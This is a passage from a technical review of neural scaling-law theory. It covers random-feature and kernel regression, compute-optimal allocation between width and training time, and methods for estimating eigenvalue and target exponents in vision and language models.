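The same equation for ν governs both sample size and width, and exchanging n and N leaves the error unchanged. For power-law eigenvalues, kν falls as k^(-(a−1)), which agrees with the simple rule at b = a.

The denominator is where the simple rule breaks down. If n is 10% larger than N, the error is 11 times what the width limit alone would give, even with noiseless labels. It diverges at n = N. The random mixtures are imperfect copies of the underlying features, and a model with just enough weights to fit every label fits these imperfections too. A tuned ridge removes the divergence. In simulations, Maloney and colleagues found that the error with the best ridge closely follows

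L_0·(1/N + 1/n)^(a−1),

where L_0 is a constant. At n = N, the error is then only 2^(a−1) times the error from one limit alone, a factor of 1.4 for a = 1.5. This formula favours increasing the number of features in proportion to the number of samples.

The power law also ends if n and N approach M, and the error then falls below the value given by the formula. Maloney and colleagues suggest that language models have not yet reached this point, but nobody knows the value of M for natural text.

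The hidden coordinates represent a nonlinear feature map, which can extend the power law beyond the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, but a random ReLU layer applied to 15,000 of them extended the power law up to about the smaller of the number of features and the number of images. N is the number of neurons in such a layer. In a lazy network, each weight supplies one gradient feature, so N is the number of weights.

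Ridge regression on random features has a similarly compact theory. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, give an equation for ν that, with the ridge written as δ, becomes

(n − df1(ν)) · (1 − df1(ν)/N) = δ/ν.

As N goes to infinity, this equation reduces to the earlier one, n = df1(ν) + δ/ν. Without a ridge (δ = 0), one of its two factors must be zero, so df1(ν) equals the smaller of n and N. With λ_i = i^(-2), 100 samples and δ = 0.01, a kernel with unlimited features has df1 = 76. Limiting the model to 100 features lowers df1 to 61.

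The formula assumes that random Gaussian mixtures can replace the actual random features. According to Ruben and colleagues, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz justified this rigorously in 2024, with a bound on the relative error. Ruben and colleagues also proved that more samples or more features never increase the predicted error when the ridge is tuned, though either can when the ridge is fixed. They confirmed both patterns with ReLU random features on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They also compared one large model with averages of several smaller ones. For the same total number of features, the single model has the lowest error when the ridge is tuned.

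### Training time and the division of compute

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) combines the limits set by sample size, network width and training time in one model. The labels come from a target built from the kernel's features, and the learner fits them by gradient descent on n samples, using N random mixtures of those features. In the model's equations, each eigenvalue λ_i is multiplied by two factors, one for the finite sample and one for the finite width. When n and N are infinite, both factors equal one and each direction converges exponentially, as derived above. When n or N is finite, the factor for the smaller one shrinks to zero at long times, and learning stalls with a fraction ν/(λ_i + ν) of each coefficient still missing, where df1(ν) = min(n, N).

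The exponents are (b−1)/a for training time and min(b−1, 2a) for samples and network width. Simulations with a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 followed the predicted curves, with exponents of 0.4 for time and 0.5 for samples and width.

The simple rule misses two effects in this model. First, limited width or data raises the error even before it becomes the main limit. Early in training, the error exceeds its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/N for any target, and a finite sample adds a similar term proportional to 1/n. These corrections grow during training until the slower power laws dominate. Second, the learner overfits as it reuses the same samples. The gap between training and test error widens, and the test error can rise again before training ends. With 128 samples, increasing the width sped up training but reduced the final error by less and less.

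The model also shows how to divide a compute budget between width and time. Training cost is proportional to N·t, and neither resource is wasted when N = t^(1/a). For a budget C this gives

t ∝ C^(a/(1+a)), N ∝ C^(1/(1+a)) and excess risk ∝ C^(-(b−1)/(1+a)).

The worked example uses 10^9 units of compute. With the same compute, about 4,000 features and t = 250,000 reduce the error from 0.0022 to 0.0013, ignoring constants. Training time should grow faster than model size, and the imbalance increases with a. Bordelon and colleagues note that this matches a small asymmetry others measured in language models and a larger one in simple vision networks.

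### One pass through the data

Many large models are trained on each example only once, so the amount of data also limits training time. With one sample per step and a bounded step size, the training time t is at most proportional to n, so n samples resolve only about n^(1/a) directions. In the worked example, a million samples would resolve 10,000 directions in a single pass, compared with a million after full training.

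*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) analyses this case for a linear model on N random mixtures of the inputs. For targets with b = a, the excess risk is of order

N^(-(a−1)) + n^(-(a−1)/a).

Label noise does not change these exponents. One pass over the data fits J ≈ n^(1/a) directions, so the noise adds about s²J/n to the error. This term also falls as n^(-(a−1)/a). Stopping after one pass therefore acts much like a ridge penalty.

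A single pass may be too short, however. With noisy labels, the best number of directions to resolve is about n^(1/b), which is more than the roughly n^(1/a) that a single pass resolves if a > b. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) shows that about n^(a/b) steps on the same data are enough to resolve the best number. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the error then falls as n^(-0.33) instead of n^(-0.25). With a million samples, repeated passes resolve about 10,000 directions instead of 1,000. In simulations with these exponents, repeated passes had lower error than a single pass when n was well below N^b. For n above N^b, network width determined the error of both methods. Up to a certain number of passes, reusing samples worked as well as training on fresh ones.

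Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, also study a single pass, but with unlimited data and a fixed compute budget. They find four main phases and three subphases, depending on how fast the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients decay. Each phase has its own exponents and best model size. The boundaries between phases depend on the relative importance of the model's capacity, the noise from random sampling of gradients, and the way the random mixtures embed the original features. The simple rule has no term for gradient noise, so its division of compute applies only in part of this phase diagram.

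### Noise from the training process

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, add random noise to every weight update. Their labels are noiseless and b = a. The bias is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each direction, that adds up to a power law. They sum the gradient over samples instead of averaging it, so the bias falls roughly as (nt)^(-(a−1)/a), which is the time rule with nt in place of t.

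Update noise accumulates in the weights and adds error in proportion to t^(1/a), so the total error reaches a minimum and then rises. For a = 1.5, the best stopping time is β/6, where 2/β is the variance of the update noise per unit time. Kramp and colleagues stress that this time does not depend on n or N. This is partly a matter of units, because when the loss is averaged over samples instead of summed, the best stopping time is n times larger and so grows with the sample size. A stronger ridge prevents the late rise but barely changes the minimum.

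Width has a different effect here than in the other models because the target and the learner share the same N features, so reducing N also removes directions from the target. The correction for finite N lowers the error at a given time, whereas in the model of Bordelon and colleagues a smaller N prevents the learner from fitting part of the target.

### Do spectra explain the scaling laws of large networks?

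The test error of large neural networks often falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute spent on training. Companies use these regularities, called neural scaling laws, to decide how large a model to train. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the exponents are often around 0.1. The solvable models reproduce much of this behaviour, with the error falling as a power of each resource and flattening when another runs short. A natural explanation for the small exponents is that b is close to 1 for many real targets.

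A power law alone is weak evidence for this explanation because several other mechanisms also produce one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives scaling laws from percolation, a model of how random connections form clusters. Other theories assume that networks learn many discrete skills whose frequencies follow a power law. A theory must therefore predict the exponents as well as the power-law form.

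Bordelon and colleagues tried this with a residual network, a standard image classifier, trained to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-5M. They measured the tangent kernel at initialization and found a = 2.0 and b = 1.15, which predicts that the error falls as C^(-0.05), so halving it takes about a million times more compute. Networks trained in the lazy regime matched this prediction closely. Ordinary networks, which learn their features, improved substantially faster, so the spectrum at initialization does not explain their scaling.

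*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) examines how much nonlinearity can be added to a network without changing the kernel exponents. The analysis starts from an infinitely wide network and adds a small interaction between directions, of the kind that finite width or a modified loss would cause. For targets with b > 1, the effect of the interaction fades as the sample grows, and the exponents return to their kernel values. The calculation covers only weak departures from the lazy regime, so it doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR-5M.

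### Spectral position in trained networks

A trained network might still work its way down a spectrum, even if the spectrum changes along the way. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, devised a way to check this without computing the kernel's eigenvalues, which is too expensive for large models. Their spectral position is

Σ_k g_k p_k,

where p_k is the k-th eigenvalue of the network's current tangent kernel divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. The weight g_k is the share of the squared loss gradient, taken with respect to the outputs, that lies along the k-th eigenvector. A value near 1 means that the strongest direction drives learning, and a value near 0 means that the remaining error lies along weak directions.

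The sum equals the squared gradient with respect to the weights, divided by the product of two quantities that can be calculated from individual training examples with little compute. Measuring the sum less than doubles the compute needed for training. For random features at initialization, the sum should in theory equal the inverse of the participation ratio, and measurements for spectra with exponents from 1 to 3 matched this value.

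Under the simple rule, the remaining error lies in directions with eigenvalues of about 1/t or less while training time t is the limit, so the spectral position should fall roughly as 1/t.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of various sizes on a collection of simple stories, and similar models to predict the next pixel in CIFAR-5M images. In both cases, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models and reached lower values in larger ones. For the image models, larger models still reached lower values under a parameterization that keeps the strength of feature learning the same at every width. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that larger models achieve lower loss because they can keep learning from weaker directions.

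The measurements fit that account but don't establish it, because a low spectral position can mean either that a model is learning weak directions or that it has stopped learning. Once a model with N fixed features and unlimited data has converged, the gradient with respect to its weights is zero, even though it hasn't learned the part of the target that its features can't represent. Its spectral position is then zero too. The width cut-off of a fixed-feature model therefore doesn't explain why the spectral position of small models levels off above zero.

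The experiments also show that the spectrum itself changes. Nikolaou and colleagues retrained the last layer with all the others frozen. At every size, models with pretrained frozen layers reached lower spectral positions than models with random frozen layers. The sum of the kernel's eigenvalues stayed constant when the earlier layers were frozen but rose during ordinary training, offsetting about one order of magnitude of the fall in spectral position. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that showing how feature learning causes these changes would require experiments that manipulate the spectrum directly.

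### A rival explanation for language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models. They derive the data exponent from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The argument uses two measured power laws:

- The strongest correlation between tokens (words or word fragments) that are m positions apart falls as m^(-c).
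- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous m tokens, approaches its limit as m^(-g).

In a text of n tokens, random fluctuations in measured correlations are of order n^(-1/2). A model can detect a correlation at distance m only if m^(-c) exceeds this noise, so it can use about n^(1/(2c)) previous tokens. Inserting this distance into the second power law gives

excess loss ∝ n^(-g/(2c)).

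The measured values of g were 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of short synthetic stories, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Transformers of two common designs, trained from scratch on various amounts of text, matched the predicted slopes well, especially at long context lengths. Loss curves for different context lengths also fell onto one curve when rescaled by the same two exponents, which is a stricter test than matching a slope.

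However, only one of the two inputs, the correlation exponent c, comes from the text alone. The uncertainty given long contexts cannot be estimated by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues took g from the losses of the models they trained on the most data. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach. They expect this to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. The two theories therefore describe different learners. For language models trained on ample compute, the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues has the stronger evidence so far, because it predicted measured exponents of networks that learn their features.

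Cagnetta and colleagues also cite studies that obtained power-law scaling from data without any explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. A power law in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for this scaling.

### What covariance leaves out

A broader objection is that second-order statistics (variances and correlations) miss what makes large models useful. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the data are Gaussian noise with a power-law covariance, and the target is a random linear function. The error follows a scaling law, although the data contain no grammar, facts or reasoning to learn. A smooth scaling curve is therefore little evidence of what kind of structure a network has learned. Maloney and colleagues infer from their result that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, although feature learning clearly changed the exponent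 on CIFAR-5M.

The objection is strongest against theories that use only the covariance of the inputs. Kernel theory also uses the target's coefficients on nonlinear eigenfunctions, so b reflects higher-order structure, but only through the share of the target at each rank. Two tasks with the same coefficients have the same predicted error, even if one is detecting faces and the other is reproducing a random function.

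The theory also assumes that training examples are interchangeable random draws. Maloney and colleagues cite work in which clever pruning of the training set made error fall exponentially instead of as a power law. Selecting examples changes the training distribution, so an exponent computed from the original data may no longer apply.

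## Estimating the exponents in wide neural networks

Applying these formulas to a real dataset requires values for a and b. The exponents describe the kernel averaged over the whole data distribution, but an experimenter only has the matrix K of kernel values between n inputs. The eigenvalues of K, divided by n, estimate λ_1, λ_2, and so on. These estimates are accurate for the largest eigenvalues but poor for the small ones, which determine the exponent.

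### Computing the kernel matrix

For an infinitely wide network, the entries of K have exact formulas that software can evaluate layer by layer. Simon and colleagues computed their convolutional tangent kernels this way, and each matrix took about four GPU-days. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used actual residual networks instead. For each image, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, then took inner products of these gradients. A classifier with 100 classes has 100 outputs, so the full matrix would have 100n rows. Because the output layer had random weights, every output had the same kernel on average, so they computed the kernel of only one.

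### Fitting a line to the sorted eigenvalues

The obvious method is to sort the eigenvalues of K/n, plot them against rank on logarithmic axes, and fit a line, whose slope estimates −a. Experimenters usually drop the largest 20 or so eigenvalues, because in real data these rarely follow the power law of the tail.

The remaining eigenvalues are biased. The n sample eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which equals the sum of all the true eigenvalues, so the variance beyond rank n has to show up somewhere among the first n. Random overlaps between directions also push strong eigenvalues up and weak ones down. The equation for ν, extended to negative values of δ, gives the net effect. For ranks j well below n, the j-th eigenvalue of K/n is about

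λ_j · [1 + (1/n) Σ_{i≠j} λ_i/(λ_j − λ_i)].

Weaker directions raise the estimate, and stronger ones lower it. For a power law, the bracket becomes 1 + c·j/n with c = −(π/a)/tan(π/a). By the same equation, the smallest sample eigenvalue is a fixed multiple of λ_n.

| Feature exponent a | Error at rank n/100 | Smallest sample eigenvalue divided by λ_n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +10% | 9.1 |
| 1.2 | +4.5% | 4.2 |
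| 1.5 | +1.2% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.6% | 0.26 |

A fitted line is too shallow when a is close to 1, and too steep near the end of the spectrum when a is 2 or more.

The estimated exponent also depends on which ranks are fitted. Simon and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of synthetic data with a = 1.1 and three million directions. The formula above gives a local slope of about 1.04 at rank 20 and 0.88 at rank 100. Their fit, which left out the first 20 eigenvalues, gave 0.90. In this example, the ranks low enough to give an unbiased estimate are the ones an experimenter would have to discard with real data.

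Repeating the fit at several sample sizes shows which ranks are reliable, because the curves coincide only at those ranks. Wei and colleagues did this for a residual network on CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 100 classes). The eigenvalues converged slowly, and the curve for a single sample size did not show the true trend.

Some bias corrections estimate sums of powers of the eigenvalues instead of individual eigenvalues. The average of K(x, x')² over pairs of different inputs is an unbiased estimate of Σλ_i², and the average of K(x, x')K(x', x'')K(x'', x) over triples of different inputs is an unbiased estimate of Σλ_i³. The corrected participation ratio of Chun and colleagues also leaves out repeated inputs. But these sums provide little information about the tail. For a = 1.2, directions beyond rank 10 contribute only about 2% of Σλ_i².

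### The trace of the inverse

A better method uses the quantity ν itself:

1. Draw n inputs at random and compute their kernel matrix K_n.
2. Compute ν_n = 1/Tr(K_n^(-1)), without a ridge.
3. Double n and repeat, averaging over several random draws at each size.
4. Plot log ν_n against log n. The slope is −a.

This works because ν falls as n^(-a) when there is no ridge. Wei and colleagues proved that the trace scales this way, assuming that a standard law for random matrices holds for the features. The trace of the inverse is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalues, which are also the most biased, dominate it. Their bias is the same factor at every n, so it shifts the line without changing its slope. For a = 1.1, the smallest sample eigenvalue is 9.1 times λ_n at both n = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

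On the synthetic data with a = 1.1, the method gave 1.13. Simon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the cutoff at three million directions. The method requires no choice of ranks, although the experimenter still chooses the range of n. The slope between n and 2n, log₂(ν_n/ν_2n), gives a local exponent and shows whether a single value of a describes the data.

The method is sensitive to numerical problems. With a = 2 and 10,000 samples, the largest eigenvalue is about 160 million times the smallest, so single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, is not precise enough. If the same image appears twice, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

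### Finite width

A network with finitely many neurons has a slightly different kernel for each random draw of its weights. Ruben and colleagues write the kernel of N random features as an average over N neurons. This average converges to a fixed kernel as N grows, and for a given pair of inputs, its deviation from the limit shrinks as 1/√N.

Even at large N, this can distort the measured exponent. In the random-feature equations of Simon and colleagues, the trace estimate without a ridge becomes

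1/Tr(K_n^(-1)) ≈ ν(1 − n/N), for n < N.

The extra factor adds (n/N)/(1 − n/N) to the measured exponent, which is 0.11 when n is a tenth of N and 1.0 when n is half of N. An experimenter should therefore keep n far below N or divide the estimate by 1 − n/N.

For a tangent kernel, N is the number of weights. ResNet-18, the smallest network that Wei and colleagues used, has about 11 million, which seems large enough for any n they could reach. But n/N is only a rough guide, because gradients with respect to different weights depend on the same neurons and so are far from independent. Comparing estimates from several random initializations is a more direct check.

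Ruben and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from the infinite-width kernel, then accounting for N separately in the error formula. In their ReLU experiments on CIFAR-10, adding samples or features usually reduced the error more than averaging several models did. They infer that most of the error came from bias in the average model, not from variation due to the random draw of the features.

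### Estimating the target exponent

There are several ways to estimate b, and they differ in what they allow an experimenter to test afterwards.

The tail-sum method of Spigler and colleagues does not use test error, but it has the same finite-sample problems as the eigenvalue fit. On the synthetic data of Simon and colleagues, where b was 1.3, it gave an estimate of 1.37. This 5% error in b leads to a 23% error in the predicted learning-curve exponent, which becomes 0.37 instead of 0.30.

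Wei and colleagues used the labels together with the inverse of the kernel matrix. In the notation used here, their random-matrix law gives

yᵀ(K_n + δI)^(-1)y ≈ Σ v_i²/(λ_i + ν).

Up to the rank where λ_i = ν, the terms are close to v_i²/λ_i ∝ i^(a−b), so without a ridge the sum grows as n^(1+a−b) when b < 1 + a. The trace Tr(K_n^(-1)) grows as n^a. Their ratio,

yᵀK_n^(-1)y / Tr(K_n^(-1)) ∝ n^(-(b−1)),

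therefore falls at the same rate as the test error, although it uses only training data. Label noise adds s²·Tr(K_n^(-1)) to the numerator on average, so the ratio levels off at s², and a fit that ignores the noise makes b look too close to 1.

Simon and colleagues measured the learning curve directly. They fitted the training labels exactly for increasing n, plotted the test error on log-log axes and read off the slope −(b−1). This gave the correct value, 1.30, on the synthetic data. A straight line is also a sign of clean labels, because noise would flatten the curve.

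However, a value of b estimated from a learning curve cannot be used to predict that curve, because the prediction would match by construction. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem in their ridge experiments by fitting b only to the errors at zero ridge.

The estimate by Wei and colleagues is closely related to cross-validation, though it is not circular. Generalized cross-validation uses yᵀG²y, where G = (K + δI)^(-1), and this quantity is the rate at which yᵀGy falls as the ridge δ grows. The estimate's agreement with the measured learning curve therefore mainly confirms the random-matrix formulas.

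### Measured exponents and learning curves

The table gives Wei and colleagues' estimates, converted to a and b. They computed these from increasingly large subsets of the training data. The predicted γ is b − 1, and the measured γ is the slope of the test error with the best ridge at each sample size. The pretrained networks had first been trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset (training images available) | Tangent kernel | a | b | Predicted γ | Measured γ |
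|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (60,000) | ResNet-18, random | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST (60,000) | ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | ResNet-18, random | 1.54 | 1.07 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | ResNet-34, random | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
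| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | ResNet-34, pretrained | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, dishes (75,750) | ResNet-101, pretrained | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

The paper prints the last measured value as 0.985 in one place and 0.099 in another. The first almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point, since 0.0985 rounds to 0.099.

The predictions are within 18% of the measured exponents, and six of the seven are too high. But for the random ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, halving the error would take about 36,000 times as many images under the predicted exponent and about 130,000 times as many under the measured one.

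Wei and colleagues also tested an estimate based on the eigenvalues alone, with a fitted signal strength and noise level. For the random network on Fashion-MNIST, it predicted an exponent of 0.008 instead of 0.166. Generalized cross-validation, which uses the labels, did far better. Over a wide range of sample sizes and ridges, more than 90% of its test error predictions had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. This supports using random-matrix formulas for the kernels of real networks.

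In every row, b is smaller than a, so by the formula of Simon and colleagues, some ridge helps even when the labels are clean. For the random network on Fashion-MNIST, the best ridge should leave training error at about 35% of test error. Simon and colleagues found that a ridge close to zero was best for their convolutional kernels on similar datasets, so the relation between a and b depends on the kernel as well as the images. Bordelon and colleagues found a = 2.0 for another random residual network on images similar to CIFAR-10, compared with 1.54 in the table. An exponent reported for a dataset is hard to interpret without the kernel, the labels and the fitted range.

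### Comparing the whole density

The methods above summarize a spectrum by its slope. A stricter test compares the full distribution of sample eigenvalues with the distribution expected under a power law at the same sample size.

The equation for ν gives this distribution. The trace of (K + δI)^(-1) is the sum of 1/(k_j + δ) over the eigenvalues k_j of K, and it equals 1/ν. Setting δ to −x − ε√(−1), with ε very small, makes the imaginary part of each term negligible unless k_j is close to x. The imaginary part of 1/ν, divided by π, is therefore the density of eigenvalues near x. The equation n = df1(ν) + δ/ν still determines ν, so we can solve it numerically for each x. Statisticians call this version the Silverstein equation.

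*Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* compares eigenvalue histograms with predicted curves. On synthetic power-law data, the histograms scattered evenly around the curves, so systematic deviations in real data are unlikely to be sampling noise.

| Data | Features | Fitted exponent | Agreement with the predicted density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 3,072 raw pixel values | from the leading eigenvalues | very poor |
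| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 10,000 random ReLU features | 1.22 | close, except at the smallest eigenvalues |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 10,000 random ReLU features | none that fits well | poor |
| Wikipedia text, 7,216 distinct tokens | 8,000 ReLU features | 1.0 | good, with small oscillations |
| Wikipedia text, 7,216 distinct tokens | 4,000 ReLU features | 0.98 | good, with small oscillations |

The covariance eigenvalues of the raw CIFAR-10 pixels follow a straight line over part of a log-log plot, then drop off more like a geometric sequence. The eigenvalues for random ReLU features of the same images follow a power law much more closely, as Maloney and colleagues also observed. The exponent 1.22 therefore describes the features, and reporting it as the input exponent of CIFAR-10 would be a mistake.

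MNIST is a counterexample. Its images span only about 711 of their 784 dimensions, mostly because some pixels near the border are blank in every image. Even after the ReLU layer, far more of its feature covariance eigenvalues are small than the fitted power law predicts.

The text result may reflect word frequencies more than other properties of language. If random vectors represent the tokens, the spectrum mostly depends on how often each token occurs, and word frequencies fall roughly as 1/rank.

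### From a straight line to a learning curve

In many applications, researchers infer that the eigenvalues follow a power law because they look straight on a log-log plot. They then assume that the power law continues beyond the measured ranks and conclude that the test error will fall as a predictable power of n.

Recordings from mouse visual cortex show how the first step, describing a spectrum with a single exponent, can fail. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) recounts the dispute. Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that the variances of neural responses along principal directions fall approximately as 1/rank. The power law persisted when the images were whitened to flatten their covariance spectrum, so it was not simply inherited from the images. Pospisil and Pillow (2025) reanalysed the recordings and found that a broken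 power law, with different exponents at low and high ranks, fits better than a single one.

A single power law and a broken one are hard to tell apart on a plot. Suppose eigenvalues fall with exponent 0.8 up to rank 100 and 1.3 after that. A straight line from rank 10 to rank 1,000 has a slope of 1.05 and stays within a factor of 1.8 of the true eigenvalues in that range. But a single power law with exponent 1.05 would put 23% of the total variance in the first 100 directions, while the true share is 49%. At rank 100,000 the line overestimates the eigenvalue by a factor of 3. If this were the spectrum of a kernel, fitting noisy labels exactly would add about 0.3s² to the error at large n, rather than the 0.05s² implied by the single power law. A broken power law has two more parameters than a single one, so it always fits at least as well, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. But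 there is little reason to expect a single exponent over many decades, since even the exact theory of polynomial features predicts slopes that drift with rank.

Nakamuta and Teramae therefore use a local exponent, the negative slope of the log-log plot at each rank. It describes only ranks within the measured range.

Real spectra also deviate from power laws in a more regular way. In the ReLU features of CIFAR-10, the difference between the measured and predicted densities oscillates at small eigenvalues, with a period of about a factor of ten. The text data show similar waves. *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* compares them to the oscillations others have found around the 1/rank law for word frequencies. It suggests they may come from discrete scale invariance, in which a pattern repeats only when the scale changes by particular factors, as it might in hierarchical data.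 For images, the product rule may be a simpler explanation. Features of each degree start at a lower eigenvalue than those of the degree before, which could produce bumps at roughly regular intervals on a logarithmic axis. Only two periods are visible, which is too few to decide between these explanations.

Small oscillations in the eigenvalues can have a large effect on a fitted exponent. If the eigenvalues oscillate by 5% around a power law, and the pattern repeats with every tenfold increase in rank, the local exponent varies by up to 0.14 in either direction. A fit over several periods averages this out, but a fit over a single tenfold range of ranks may not.

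When labels are clean, the learning-curve exponent is usually b − 1, which does not include the feature exponent. A correct prediction of the learning curve is therefore weak evidence that the eigenvalues follow a power law. Experiments that vary the ridge penalty or add label noise test the feature exponent more directly.

The error formulas require only a list of eigenvalues and target coefficients, not exponents. Karkada and colleagues obtain this list from the labels and the input covariance, which is much easier to estimate than the kernel's spectrum. CIFAR-5m has about five million images and only 3,072 input dimensions, so its sample covariance is close to the true one, whereas a kernel matrix has at most one eigenvalue per image.

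## Networks that learn their features

In an ordinary network, the hidden features change during training, so the feature exponent a changes too. Nakamuta and Teramae found an exact formula for this change in a two-layer linear network. According to their formula, a trained spectrum usually has no single exponent, because eigenvalues at different ranks change at different times.

### An exactly solvable network

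The network has D inputs, D outputs and N hidden units without a nonlinearity:

f(x) = (1/(gN)) Σ_i q_i (w_i·x),

where w_i and q_i are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit i. At the start these have variances τ_1 and τ_2. The constant g scales down the output, so a large g puts the network in the feature-learning regime.

The inputs are Gaussian with variances σ_k ∝ k^(-α). The labels come from a teacher, a fixed linear map that the network has to learn. The teacher's weights are aligned with the principal directions of the inputs, and their squared strength along direction k is μ_k ∝ k^(-β). The teacher's output variance along direction k is σ_kμ_k, so the target exponent is b = α + β.

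With unlimited data and width, each direction evolves independently and keeps its rank. The feature eigenvalue λ_k is σ_k times the mean square of the first-layer weights on direction k. If only the first layer trains,

λ_k(t) = τ_1σ_k + (g²/τ_2) · σ_kμ_k · [1 − e^(−τ_2σ_k t/g²)]².

The first part comes from the inputs and has exponent α, and the network learns the second. Early in training the bracket is roughly proportional to σ_k t, so the learned part scales as σ_k³μ_k and has exponent 3α + β. The decay is steeper at this stage because the network learns strong directions faster. Once the network has finished learning a direction, the bracket equals one and the exponent drops to α + β.

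If both layers train, their product has to reach g√μ_k in the strongest directions, and both layers grow equally. The mean square of the first-layer weights then ends near g√μ_k, which gives the exponent α + β/2.

As an example, the table gives the local exponent at three ranks for σ_k = μ_k = 1/k, g = τ_2 = 1 and τ_1 = 0.0001, when only the first layer is trained.

| Training time t | Rank 10 | Rank 100 | Rank 1,000 |
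|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.38 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.11 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.91 |

The steep stretch moves through the ranks. Its exponent doesn't reach the limiting value 3α + β = 4, which requires a direction to be far from both its initial and final values. Beyond about rank 10,000 the teacher is so weak that the inherited part stays larger than the learned part, and the exponent returns to 1.

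In the lazy regime, where g√μ_1 is much smaller than √(τ_1(2τ_1 + τ_2)), the inherited part dominates at every rank, and the exponent stays at α throughout training.

Nakamuta and Teramae checked the full solution, with both layers training, against a network of 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden units. They used α = β = 1 and 4,096 training samples, and the predicted eigenvalues closely matched the network's. The limiting exponents are hard to see at this size. Their formula gives a final local exponent of 1.6 at rank 1, about 1.83 near rank 30 and 1.5 at rank 400, so no range of ranks reaches α + β = 2.

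They then added a ReLU to the hidden units and kept the linear teacher. With strong feature learning, the exponent moved from α towards α + β over a limited range of ranks, and in the lazy regime it stayed close to α. This is a fairly mild test of the theory, because they recorded the spectrum of the hidden units before the ReLU and the teacher still shared its principal directions with the data.

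The model also needs about as many outputs as inputs. A teacher with ten outputs has at most ten nonzero μ_k, so it can change at most ten eigenvalues.

### Exponents in trained vision networks

Paquette and colleagues measured the feature covariance of every layer in three kinds of network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They fitted each exponent over ranks 11 to 200, leaving out the first ten because, in a trained network, the leading eigenvalues mostly reflect the average features of the ten classes. The exponent of the images themselves over this range is 1.35.

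| Network | Test accuracy | Exponents with random weights | Lowest layer after training | Last layer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers of 1,024 ReLU units | 58% | falls with depth to 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional, 4 blocks | 87% | between 1.05 and 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 84% | between 1.13 and 1.34 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

"Lowest layer" means the layer with the smallest exponent. Every spectrum was close to a power law in the fitted range, with R² of at least 0.97. The exponents depend on that range, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

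Training flattened the eigenvalue spectra of the middle layers and steepened that of the last layer. In the middle layers, the exponent fell from 1.35 to 0.33, so a tenfold increase in rank divides the eigenvalue by about 2 instead of about 22. The steeper last layer fits the solvable model, in which learning adds a steeper component to the inherited spectrum. The flatter middle layers do not fit it, because the local exponent in that model never falls below α.

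Normalisation can also affect the exponent, even without training. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each input's hidden vector to a standard mean and variance, lowered the final exponent of a random four-layer ReLU network from 0.95 to 0.70.

### Exponents in language models

Results for language models are less consistent. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, using copies saved at different stages of training. They fed the models web text and computed the covariance of the last layer's hidden vector for the final token.

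The exponent changed direction during training. In the first steps, while the learning rate was still rising, the features collapsed onto a few directions. The exponent then fell, and the entropy-based effective rank grew two- to threefold. Over the same period, the models increasingly reproduced the frequencies of short phrases in their training text. Later the exponent rose again while accuracy on factual questions kept improving. Intermediate layers went through the same stages. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout and did not reflect these changes.

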